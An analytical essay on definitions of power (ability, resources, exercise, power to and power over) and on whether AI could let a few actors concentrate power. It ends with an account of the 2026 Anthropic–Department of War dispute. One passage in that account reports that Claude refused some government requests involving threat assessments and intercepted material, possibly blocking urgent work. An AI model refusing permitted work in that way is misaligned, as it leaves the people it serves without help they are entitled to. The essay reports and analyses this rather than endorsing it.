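# Power as the capacity to act, and whether advanced AI could concentrate it in a few actors

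## What power means, and what it means to concentrate it

Political theorists have long disagreed about what power is. Some define it as the ability to bring something about. Others define it as the resources an actor holds, such as money, weapons, offices or computing hardware, or as what the actor actually gets done. The difference often matters little, because people with a lot of resources can usually do a lot. It matters more when a new technology changes how much anyone can do with the same resources, as artificial intelligence (AI) may.

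How powerful an actor is depends on which outcome we mean and by when. Suppose two companies each own a hundred thousand AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI systems. One company has the engineers, grid connection and permits it needs to operate a data centre. The other keeps its chips in a warehouse, with no staff to install them, no electricity contract and no legal permission to switch them on. An inventory of their chips would show no difference between them, but only the first company can train a model or run one for customers this month. The second could still sell or lease its chips, and in three years it may have a data centre of its own.

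### Four short definitions

The definition that suits the inventory best comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) headed *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, he took a man's power to be his "present means" to some future good, or at least to what looks to him like one. Power, in other words, is whatever a person has now that will help him get what he wants later. Some of these means are faculties, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Others a person acquires: riches, reputation, friends, good luck. (The list is older than *Leviathan*; *Hobbes and the Question of Power* quotes a passage from his earlier *Elements of Law* with much the same items, "place of authority" among them.)

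Hobbes leans towards treating power as holdings, but he thought some holdings give power only under certain conditions. Riches are power when their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants, whereas a miser's riches attract envy and make him a target. Noble birth is power only in states that attach privileges to it.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone, in his dealings with others, will be in a position to carry out his own will "despite resistance". The definition covers any source of power, since any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in that position. It also treats power as an ability, so a person can have power without ever using it. Weber found this concept so broad that he also defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft* or "imperative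 control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command.

Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, wanted the concept to have the place in social science that energy has in physics. His definition is the shortest of the four: power is "the production of intended effects", so a person has power to the extent that he achieves what he set out to achieve. Read literally, this defines power by its exercise, because an actor who could have produced an effect but chose not to has produced nothing. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, gives Russell's formula as the *ability* to produce intended effects, which makes power a capacity, as it is for Weber. Domhoff also cites a later version by Dennis Wrong, who defined power as a capacity to produce effects that are both intended and foreseen, in order to exclude lucky accidents.

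In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation between two people. A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway. Dahl measured A's power as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. If the probability that a student called Jones reads a certain book over the holidays is 0.01, but rises to 0.99 when Dahl threatens to fail him, Dahl's power over Jones in this matter is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98.

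The word "can" in Dahl's definition suggests that power is an ability. But Dahl also described the intuition behind it as that of a successful attempt, and his measure requires an act by A whose effect an observer could in principle record, so his account is closer than Weber's to defining power as its exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) goes further and classes both Weber and Dahl as defining power by its actual exercise. This seems too strong, at least for Weber, because being in a position to do something is different from doing it.

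### Power to, power over, and the step between having and doing

Weber's and Dahl's definitions both require a second party who resists, or who would have acted differently. Hobbes's and Russell's do not, so a farmer alone on an island who can grow enough to eat has some power by their definitions but none by Dahl's. Theorists mark this difference by distinguishing *power to* from *power over*. *Power to* is an actor's ability to bring about an outcome, such as a harvest, a bridge or a trained AI model, if it chooses to. *Power over* is an actor's ability to determine what other people do, get or can choose, even when they resist.

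In a preface that Circus Bazaar published in 2025, the political theorist Steven Lukes starts from the thinnest notion of power, the capacity of some source to produce effects of some kind, which also covers horse power and electric power. In social and political life, he thinks, people are mostly interested in the capacity to secure the compliance of others. Theorists disagree about how the two ideas are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Allen and Lukes (in his later work) hold that "power over" people, the ability to impose one's will on them, is one kind of "power to" act, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg regard the two as separate concepts that no single account should merge. Hannah Arendt instead tied power to people acting in concert. Allen and Lukes's view is useful when a technology is making some actors more capable, because it allows one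 to ask whether, and at what point, a growing ability comes to include control over other people.

*Resources* are the things an actor holds and may use to act, such as money, weapons, offices, data and chips. Dahl called them the base of power and described the base as "inert, passive". A US president dealing with a senator has patronage, a veto and some standing with the voters. None of these changes the senator's vote until the president promises a judgeship or threatens to veto a bill, and even then the senator may refuse. *Conversion* is the step from holding a resource to being able to produce an outcome with it. For the company with the warehouse, conversion requires electricity, engineers and a permit, and a delay in any one could hold up the rest.

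An actor may also have to exchange one resource for another before it can act. Russell thought that power, like energy, continually passes between forms such as wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence over opinion, and that social science should look for the laws of these changes. He believed that treating one form in isolation, especially the economic one, had led to errors of great practical importance.

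Dahl concluded that comparing two actors' power, in the strict sense, means comparing the responses each can evoke. Comparing what the actors hold, or how they use it, helps only as far as it supports an inference about those responses. But he saw no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people who respond and the change in probability into one figure. For example, he could almost always get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable.

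Resources are still useful as evidence of power. Domhoff treats great wealth and high income as signs that a group has power, not as the power itself. He considers them alongside three other signs: who holds important offices, who wins policy disputes, and whom informed observers name as powerful. Each sign can mislead; he notes, for example, that some people in leadership positions have formal authority but no real power.

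### Two meanings of concentration

People who say that power is becoming concentrated may mean that a few actors own a large share of something, or that a few actors can bring about major outcomes the rest cannot block. Either can be true without the other.

Ownership of AI chips can be a poor guide to who holds power. Suppose ten companies in a country each own a tenth of the chips, but only one has a supply of electricity, and the grid will have no spare capacity for years. Only that company can use AI for the country's economy or army, and the other nine can neither match it nor stop it. Now suppose a single company owns nine-tenths of the chips, but its engineers could walk out, the utility could cut off its electricity, and the legislature could withdraw its licence. Despite owning most of the chips, the company cannot carry through any large project that they are determined to prevent.

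The country with ten equal owners does contain a concentrated resource, electricity, but nobody would have known to count it without first asking what it takes to run a chip.

If power is the ability to act, it is *concentrated* when a few actors can bring about major outcomes and everyone else can neither bring them about nor block them. Both conditions are necessary. Power is not concentrated if everyone else can still stop the few most capable actors, or if a society is so deadlocked that nobody can achieve anything. Domhoff distinguishes collective power, a group's capacity to achieve its common goals, from distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom. A new technology could increase a society's collective power, and enable every member to do more than before, while reducing most people's ability to block the most capable few.

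The political philosopher Iris Marion Young doubted that domination in societies like the contemporary United States is best understood as concentrated power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objected to a model that treats power as something people possess in larger or smaller amounts, rather than as a relation between them, and that tends to see domination as the concentration of power in a few hands. She allowed that this model might fit some forms of domination, but argued that in contemporary industrial societies power is widely dispersed and oppression persists anyway. Her first objection counts against measuring power by ownership. It has less force against the ability-based meaning, since who can block whom is already a relation. Her second objection applies to both meanings, because evidence that power is dispersed is not evidence that nobody suffers under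 it.

Writers on AI sometimes set a higher bar for concentration. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs define power as "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours", including over resistance, a definition they credit to Weber. Their definition of "extreme" concentration has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that could override everyone else but had not yet done so would not meet this definition, although its power would already be concentrated in the ability-based sense. The stricter definition is useful for identifying the worst risks, but the ability-based one is more useful for studying how they arise because it includes this earlier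 stage.

### AI-enabled actors and the people they need

An *AI-enabled actor* is a person, company or government whose abilities depend substantially on AI systems it directs. Its resources include *compute*, the hardware and computing time needed to train and run AI systems. With enough compute and good enough models, it can direct an *AI workforce*, many AI systems doing work that people would otherwise do. The power belongs to the person or organisation in charge; Lukes likewise ascribes social power to individual or collective agents and not to machines or algorithms. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways such an actor could pull ahead of others. It may have access to better models, or to more hardware, which a small number of companies largely control. Or it may combine AI with something its rivals lack, as a government might combine it with an existing security apparatus to repress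 its citizens. Because of such differences in conversion, two actors with identical AI systems could end up with very different abilities.

Until now, most large undertakings have needed *cooperators*, the people whose work, obedience or consent an actor depends on. Hobbes held that the greatest human power is the combined power of many people who consent to unite it in one person or state. Weber observed that ruling many people usually requires a staff who will reliably carry out orders, and that a staff bound to its chief only by material interest is relatively unstable. This dependence gives cooperators leverage over their leaders, because officers can refuse orders and engineers can resign.

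Stead and Hobbs think AI could loosen that hold. A head of state or of a company might act through loyal AI systems and no longer need the generals, officials or senior executives who could once have removed him. Ordinary people might lose the leverage they have had as workers and soldiers. Stead and Hobbs propose this as a possible mechanism and don't claim that it has happened. It raises the central question of whether AI could let a few people do what once needed the cooperation of many. If it could, power might become concentrated without anyone seizing it. The same companies would own the same chips and the same people would hold the same offices, but the people they once depended on could no longer stop them by refusing to cooperate.

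## Why ability differs from resources and from use

A lump of sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Solubility is a *disposition*, a property that a thing can have while showing no sign of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one might identify solubility with the disposition to dissolve when put into water. If power is an ability, it belongs to the same broad family of properties. A parliament on its summer holiday has the power to raise income tax, even if it then leaves the tax alone for twenty years.

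Anyone who defines power as a disposition has to say what triggers it, as water triggers sugar's disposition to dissolve. The usual answer is that the actor tries to do something, as when a parliament's members decide to raise a tax.

### What would happen if A tried

According to the *conditional analysis* of ability, A has the power to bring about an outcome O if O would result from A trying to bring it about. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, traces the idea to David Hume and illustrates its appeal with Sylvia, a polite philosophy professor who is halfway through a talk. She is able to take off her shoes and leave the room, but she almost certainly won't, so the likelihood of her doing it is a poor guide to whether she can. The conditional analysis gives the right answer because she would succeed if she tried. Similarly, a government may be very unlikely to cut off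 a neighbour's gas supply and still be able to do it tomorrow.

The conditional analysis implies that people are able to do things they achieve only by luck. Suppose Susie, an uncoordinated five-year-old, throws a dart at the bullseye and hits it by a fluke. She tried and succeeded, so by this analysis she was able to hit it, which many philosophers find hard to accept. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny gave an example about himself. He was never sure whether "seize" broke the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and half the time he was right. Each time he guessed correctly, he tried to spell the word and succeeded, yet he still couldn't spell it. On this view, ability requires some control over the result.

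Mandelkern defends a version of the conditional analysis against this objection. He takes the probabilities that people assign to statements such as "Susie is able to hit the bullseye on this throw" as evidence that ability does not require control. Someone interested in power can often avoid taking sides by stating the chance of success, which fits Weber's definition of power as a probability. If a group of officers has one chance in fifty of overthrowing the government, that figure is more informative than a yes or no.

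Ignorance causes a different problem. Mirabel is an excellent darts player who, without knowing it, sees left and right reversed. When she tries to hit the left side of the board, she hits the right. The simple analysis implies that she can't hit the left side, but in a clear sense she can, because she only has to aim at the right. Mandelkern and his co-authors therefore amended the analysis in 2017. In their version, A can bring about O if trying some action practically available to A would result in O.

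Under the amended version, actors can have powers they don't know about. For example, a firm that makes an obscure valve might be able to halt a rival's factory by withholding the valve, without ever having realized it. This power hardly matters for predicting what the firm will do this week, but it may matter a great deal over ten years, since someone at the firm could discover it.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, doubts that A has to try to bring about an outcome to have power over it. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. The godfather has power by Abizadeh's test, which is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Abizadeh is arguing against the political scientist Keith Dowding, who holds that people who merely benefit from a social structure have "systematic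 luck" and not power. In an interview with New Philosopher, Dowding traced such luck to the structure of resources and preferences. The godfather could also have given an order, so he has power whether the test is trying or favouring. The choice of test matters more for someone whose admirers would do anything for her as long as she never asked, because she would pass the favouring test but fail if she tried by asking.

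### The exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy

Kenny also identified two mistaken ways of reducing an ability to something easier to observe. The *exercise fallacy* reduces a power to its use, and the *vehicle fallacy* reduces it to whatever makes it possible. Peter Morriss developed the point in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987).

John Stuart Mill's marriage shows why it is a mistake to equate power with its use, which is known as the exercise fallacy. Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, and perhaps refused to use it. A historian who counted the times he overrode her might find none and conclude that he had no such power. But as Abizadeh points out, Mill's power was his ability to get his way, whether or not he wished to. He couldn't give it up without a change in the law.

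Russell's definition of power as the production of intended effects, read literally, mistakenly equates power with its use. Dahl came close to the same mistake while trying to make claims about power testable. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had claimed that a "power elite" dominated the post-war United States. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2017) recounts Dahl's complaint that nobody could test this claim, because Mills had not specified the decisions, people and issues he had in mind. Dahl wanted to see a group's preferences regularly prevail in specified situations before he would call the group powerful. This is a sensible demand for evidence, but a lack of recorded victories does not establish a lack of power, because a group that everyone expects to win may never have to fight.

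The standard example of the vehicle fallacy is whisky, which can make people drunk because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle of that power, and the fallacy is to equate the two. A chemist can measure the alcohol in millilitres, but whether a glass makes someone drunk also depends on the drinker. Someone who infers from a warehouse full of chips that its owner can train a model this month makes the same mistake. On a strict reading, Hobbes also made it when he identified a man's power with his present means.

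An observer who looks only at how actors have used power will overlook those who have not yet had occasion to act, and one who counts only resources will overrate anyone with a large stock of things they can't use.

### Ability and ableness

A pianist on a train has the *ability* to play a sonata, because she could play it if there were a piano. She lacks what Morriss called *ableness*, which is what someone can do in her actual circumstances. If the warehouse company hired good engineers but still had no electricity, it too would have ability without ableness. A rival who wants to know whether the company can release a model before Christmas should ask about its ableness. A regulator planning five years ahead should also ask which of the company's abilities a new power line would turn into ableness.

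Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argued that the distinction between ableness and ability fails logically, using the example of a committee vote. Suppose four members of a five-member committee split evenly, so the fifth decides the vote. The political philosopher Brian Barry held that this voter has power as ableness but not as ability. Dowding argued that she has neither. *Power and luck* (2012) quotes a passage of his that suggests why. An actor's decisiveness varies with other people's preferences, while the actor's power stays the same. The fifth member has one vote like everyone else, and she was lucky that the others divided evenly. Dowding still thought a similar distinction was important for moral questions about power and liberty.

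Pamela Pansardi, a political scientist at the University of Pavia, raised a different objection, that the distinction was redundant. Morriss replied in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* (2012) that she had usefully drawn attention to the difference between the terms "power" and "ability" but had not shown that the distinction was redundant. He thought her emphasis on how much people depend on one another was an important point about society but did not change the concept of power as an ability.

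With social power, it is hard to say where an agent stops and her circumstances begin. A prime minister's majority in parliament could count as part of her or part of her circumstances. But anyone who says that an actor can do something has to say under what conditions, whether or not they use a special word for it.

### Why resources may not carry over

Those conditions include what the actor is trying to do, and to whom. The United States had nuclear weapons and many soldiers and still failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam. David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), called this kind of surprise "the paradox of unrealized power". One explanation is that American leaders had the power but lacked the skill or the will to use it. Baldwin preferred to say that the country's resources suited other tasks, and he compared a state in this position to a card player who has "a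 great bridge hand" but is playing poker. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, for example, may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they do little to win over the people of a distant country.

Baldwin had two reasons for preferring other explanations of failure to a lack of skill or will. First, blaming skill or will lets analysts avoid admitting that they overrated a country. He imagines an analyst who thinks two-headed goats make a country powerful and, when a country with many of them loses a world war, blames poor leadership. Second, such explanations draw attention away from the party being influenced. If A threatens to beat B, and B is a masochist, the threat will fail however well A delivers it.

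Baldwin contrasted his approach with a formula that Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, had published in *World Power Assessment* (1975):

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline's measure of a country's perceived power combines its population and territory, economic capability, military capability, strategic purpose and will to pursue a national strategy. He gave the United States 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5. For strategic purpose alone, he rated the Americans at 0.3 and the Soviets at 0.8. These scores don't show what either country could get any other country to do.

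Economic resources are easier to exchange than political ones. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state with a nuclear deterrent can't trade it for the leadership of the Third World. Baldwin thought that politics has no equivalent of money, and that a political resource can even become a liability. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose. He did accept that some resources are useful with more people and for more purposes than others, including money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises. He proposed only that analysts assume a resource is specific to its situation until they find evidence against it. Vietnam alone could not establish more than that, since poor leadership and unsuitable resources can both contribute to the same defeat.

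Baldwin wanted analysts to include the chance of successful conversion when they first estimate a state's capabilities, so his criticism doesn't require giving up the idea of conversion. An analyst who does this asks about skill and suitable resources before crediting an actor with an ability, and so can't cite a lack of them afterwards as an excuse.

### The case for counting resources

Dowding thinks the charge of a vehicle fallacy is itself a mistake, and he subtitled his *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) *The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy*. He accepts that power is a disposition, and *Power and luck* quotes him calling it one. But he thinks reducing power to resources is not a fallacy as long as one measures the resources relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on its distribution.

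Suppose Anna goes to a house auction with £500,000 and every other bidder has £100,000. She can have any house that comes up. If every bidder has £500,000, she has the same money but no special power. A critic of resource measures will say that power must differ from resources, because her power changed while her money didn't. Dowding can answer that the critic should have measured Anna's money relative to the other bidders', which changed along with her power. He concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power.

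A defender of this view could argue that the warehouse inventory was misleading only because it was incomplete. Electricity, engineers and permits are resources too, and a full list, including what suppliers and rivals hold, would have shown which company could train a model. Even skill can go on the list, and Baldwin himself treats it as another resource. If two actors matched on everything on this list, it is hard to see what could make one more able than the other. Resources are also easier to measure, because researchers can count money, votes and chips before anyone acts, whereas an untested ability gives them nothing to count.

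In a later edition of *Rational Choice and Political Power*, Dowding argued that power needs no formal definition and relied on a conception based on resources. Pansardi replied in 2021 by examining how power relates to the resources behind it, and concluded that we do need a concept of power. In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti similarly complains that the debate as a whole has replaced the question of what power is with the question of how it works.

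Pansardi's conclusion looks right, because whoever draws up the complete list needs an outcome in mind and some idea of what it would take to achieve it. Baldwin notes that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century, because no one had any use for them. Similarly, Anna's share of the money matters because the auctioneer sells the houses to the highest bidder, and it would get her nothing if they were allocated by lottery.

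Dowding's point about measurement still holds, and people who define power as ability should accept it, because what an actor can do depends on what others hold. Estimating abilities one actor at a time would lead to much the same error as counting chips.

### Is there a general theory of power?

Much of the interest in measuring power comes from the hope that power will explain social events in general, as Russell thought it would. Menge doubts that it can. To do so, he argues, power would have to be a *stable causal capacity*, one that tends to have its characteristic effect in many settings and does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them, as with aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches.

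Menge describes a boss who can make her staff work late because they are afraid she will fire them. Her firings take effect only because the personnel department, the IT department and the security guards carry them out, and they do so because everyone is fond of her and can't bear to see her sad. She does have the ability to make people work late, but knowing its source would not help anyone understand other bosses, and she would lose it if she became less lovable.

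He looks for a firmer basis in force, in resources and in acceptance. An armed robber can get a wallet by force. She can also make her victim sign over the deed to his house, but she won't own the house unless many other people treat the signature as valid. Resources aren't a firmer basis either, because access to a resource is already a social ability that depends on other people standing back and letting one use it. This objection counts against Dowding if he means to explain power as well as measure it, since explaining power by resources assumes the power to get access to them. Acceptance can be just as fragile. The members of a cooperative may agree to let one of them assign the work, then change their minds when better jobs turn up elsewhere.

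Menge does not claim to have refuted every possible theory. Some combination of the three might prove stable, and he leaves room for narrower theories, such as one about the role of force in mostly peaceful democracies. He also defends power against Morriss's broader objection that dispositions explain nothing. Saying that opium has a power to make people sleepy, for example, does not explain how it does so. Menge answers that a disposition has a causal basis, and that knowing this basis can help explain what happens. If he is right, "power" can mean an ability, while resources and other people's conduct explain why someone has it.

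His argument is a serious problem for the inference that a powerful country will get its way in the next dispute because it did in the last one. It is much less of a problem for the claim that a particular actor can achieve a stated outcome by a given date, because that claim can include local conditions that a general theory must omit.

### Owning a model and achieving an outcome

Suppose a company owns a trained AI model that reads chest X-rays. This means it has a very large file of numbers and the legal right to use it. If the company tried, could it ensure that every patient who has a chest X-ray in one country's public hospitals next year gets an accurate diagnosis within an hour?

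The model would have to be reliably accurate on images from those hospitals' own machines, since a good score on one batch might be luck, like Kenny's spelling. The company would need enough compute and electricity for the busiest hour of the week, and engineers willing to run the service. It would also depend on people it does not employ. The regulator must license the model, the hospitals must send their images, and if the law requires a doctor to sign each diagnosis, doctors must be on duty overnight. Until the regulator grants the licence, the company has at most the ability and not the ableness, like the pianist on the train.

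Now suppose the company instead wants the health ministry to pay double for the service. The model's accuracy may matter less than who else has one. If six other firms have equally good models, the ministry can go to them. If nobody else has one, the company may get its price and, with it, some power over the ministry, even though its model is the same in both cases. Dowding makes the same point about money.

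A general-purpose model might transfer between tasks better than Baldwin's bombers did. The system that reads the X-rays might also write the software that connects it to the hospitals and draft the application to the regulator. In that case it would belong near money and information in Baldwin's ranking of resources, though how far this holds depends on what organisations manage to do with such systems. The regulator would still have to approve the application and, as Menge's argument suggests, other people would have to keep cooperating. If the hospitals stopped sending images, the company would still own the model but would have no patients to diagnose with it.

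## When greater ability becomes power over others

The X-ray company's power over the health ministry depended on whether the ministry could get an equally good model elsewhere, so an actor can apparently become much more capable without gaining control over anyone. But some theorists think that "power to" and "power over" are a single concept.

### One concept or two

In *Power to and power over* (2012), Pansardi argues that "power to" and "power over" are two aspects of one concept, social power. Theorists commonly treat "power over" as a relation between people and "power to" as a disposition of one person, but she holds that "power to" also refers to social relations, so both expressions describe the same kind of social fact. A baker, for instance, can open a shop only if a landlord rents her the premises, a mill sells her flour and nobody smashes the windows.

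Pansardi also argues that, by Dowding's own definition, power to bring about an outcome is already power over people. Following Barry, Dowding defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. He defined power as the probability of getting it if you act, whatever other people prefer. Pansardi points out that an actor with this power would get the outcome even if others opposed it, and must therefore be able to override them.

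This seems right only for outcomes that matter to somebody else. If the baker's ovens wake the neighbours at four in the morning and they can't stop her, she determines that they get less sleep. But she overrides no one by baking if nobody can hear the ovens.

Morriss replies that people's dependence on one another is a fact about society and doesn't change the concept of ability. This reply has some force. But Pansardi accepts that the power to act and power over others can be distinguished in analysis, so on either view it makes sense to ask whether a more capable actor has gained power over others. Her argument is a useful warning against estimating what a company can do without considering how others would react.

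### When everyone can gain

In a 1957 review of Mills's *The Power Elite*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons objected that Mills treated power as "zero-sum", so that any power one group has is power another group lacks. Parsons thought a society could produce more power in total, just as an economy can produce more wealth.

In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Talcott Parsons defined power as a general capacity to get members of a collective organisation to meet binding obligations. People accept these obligations as legitimate because they serve collective goals, and anyone who refuses can expect a penalty. He compared power with money. A bank lends out much of its deposits, so depositors and borrowers can both spend, as long as the depositors don't all withdraw their money at once. Similarly, citizens who trust a government may let it take on projects they never specifically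 approved, which lets the country do more than before. If they lose that trust, the government has to fall back on force, which achieves much less.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens replied in 1968 that Parsons's definition of power obscured conflict. If power serves collective goals by definition, it is hard to say that officials who enrich themselves at the public's expense are using power. Parsons was right that everyone's power to do things can grow together, but we would still need to know who can then override whom.

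Suppose a town has ten builders, each of whom can build ten houses a year. A new tool doubles what every builder can do, so together they can build 200 houses a year instead of 100. If the town wants 500, every builder gains. If it wants only 100, they compete for the same work as before, and each can still expect about a tenth of it.

Equal gains can still change who can harm whom. A tool that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the attacker, who may need only one unrepaired flaw, and the defender, who has to repair many. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some organisations in a pilot programme for Claude Mythos, a cybersecurity model from the AI company Anthropic, reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how many have been repaired, and it expects verification to become a bottleneck.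 If attackers had the same tool, defenders could be worse off than when neither side had it, because repairing flaws takes longer than finding them.

Suppose instead that the tool raises one builder's output tenfold, to 100 houses, and leaves the other nine at ten each. In the town that wants 500 houses, the others still sell everything they can build, and more families have homes. In the town that wants 100, the same tool would let her supply the whole market. If she can also undercut the others, she can decide which of them gets any work, and so she has power over them.

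Finally, suppose she can build no more than before but has found a way to disable the other builders' cranes. She can now decide whether her nine competitors work. This is still "power to" in the broad sense, because stopping the cranes is an outcome she can bring about. It fits Allen and Lukes's view that "power over" is one kind of "power to", and it shows that an actor can gain power over others while the town as a whole becomes less able to build.

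### The missing premises

The builders suggest what someone needs to establish before moving from "AI greatly increases what this actor can do" to "this actor gains power over others". Stated in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. AI greatly increases what actor A can do.
2. Some of the outcomes A can now bring about matter to other people, who want something incompatible with them.
3. Those people lack access to AI, or to anything else, that would let them match A.
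4. They can neither escape the effects, for instance by turning to another supplier, nor defend themselves against them.
5. Therefore A can determine what those people do, get or can choose, and has gained power over them if it could not do so before.

Evidence for the first premise is the easiest to find. Booz Allen, a contractor in the Mythos pilot, reported that one analyst reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, and said the same job used to take a larger team several months. This is the firm's own account, and even if it is accurate, it isn't evidence for premises two to four, because a company can check its own software faster without gaining power over anyone.

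Premise two fails when people want different things that don't conflict, as in the town with plenty of demand. Premise three is a reason to believe premise four. One side may be helpless even when attackers and defenders have the same tool, while a person with no AI may be safe if a court will protect her. Power over others depends on whether people can leave or defend themselves, and unequal access to AI is often why they can't.

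There is reasonable evidence that access to hardware is unequal. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures measure resources, not whether customers could switch between the three cloud companies or whether a government could force any of them to serve a customer.

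### Three accounts of AI and power

Writers on AI start at different points in this inference. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Power and AI* (2022) starts close to the conclusion, with the power that some people exercise over others through AI systems that determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. A search engine's ranking affects what its users find out, and an automated credit check may decide whether someone gets a loan. The bank using the credit check needn't be able to do anything new, since it may have refused loans for a century with human clerks.

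Lazar's account works well for identifying existing power over people, including power spread over many small decisions. It applies even if no single actor becomes extraordinarily capable. Lazar doesn't treat all such power as wrong, and he asks separately what justifies its use, how people exercise it and whether they have the authority to do so.

Stead and Hobbs's definition of power covers both power to and power over, since it includes success against resistance but doesn't require it. The disempowerment of a majority, which they require for extreme concentration, could in their view take several forms. A government might use AI for mass surveillance and political repression, for instance, or a company that controls computing services on which whole industries depend might dictate terms to them. In both examples they add a conflict of interests and a lack of alternatives to the bare ability,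 which are roughly premises two and four. (The power to dominate people without using it raises a separate question about limits.)

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two stages by which greater ability could become power over others. In the first, automation concentrates the power "to get stuff done". The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, but a small group with a large AI workforce might manage something on that scale without them, though how far AI can replace people is a separate question. In the second stage, a few people come to make all the important decisions about the future.

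The charity doesn't think the second stage follows automatically. It points out that people who are powerful today will fight to stay powerful, and that having very good AI doesn't put anyone in charge of key institutions. It describes three ways an actor with such AI could still gain power over others: using the AI to seize control of institutions, becoming rich enough to influence or bypass them, and undermining most people's ability to understand events and coordinate. The third bears directly on premise four, because people can't defend themselves against something they don't know is happening.

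It also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. The cost of AI might shift from expensive training to running the models, which would let more companies compete at the frontier. Rapid AI self-improvement might never start, or might end before the leader got far ahead. Competition might keep giving ordinary customers better models. Each would weaken the third or fourth premise while leaving the first true, so someone could accept very optimistic forecasts of AI's abilities and still doubt that those abilities will give a few people power over everyone else.

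### Anthropic and the Department of War

Stead and Hobbs see "a warning shot" in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Each side accused the other of having, or wanting, too much power over it.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for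 surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

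Anthropic had little technical ability to exercise such a veto. Once the Department had deployed a Claude model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what anyone typed into it, and had no technical way to enforce its usage terms. An official at first declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to interfere with Claude before or during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

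A supplier can also shape a model's behaviour before delivery. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the later appeal, the record in that case described Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material about violence. Such a refusal requires no contract or phone call, and it may stop a user who has an urgent task and no other model available. However, the Department tests each new version before approving it for use.

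The Department also had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September the Department was about to finish moving its classified AI work elsewhere. The move had taken more than six months, and the Department had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months of that time, so it did depend on Anthropic, but only temporarily. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a transition.

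The government could impose much more on Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

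This power came from the government's legal authority and from the number of companies that want its business, not from AI. Hegseth tried to use the government's power over its contractors to gain power over Anthropic, which had refused its terms, by forbidding them to deal with the company. Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March, and in August she ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban on contractors. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that a senior Department official had emailed the company the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

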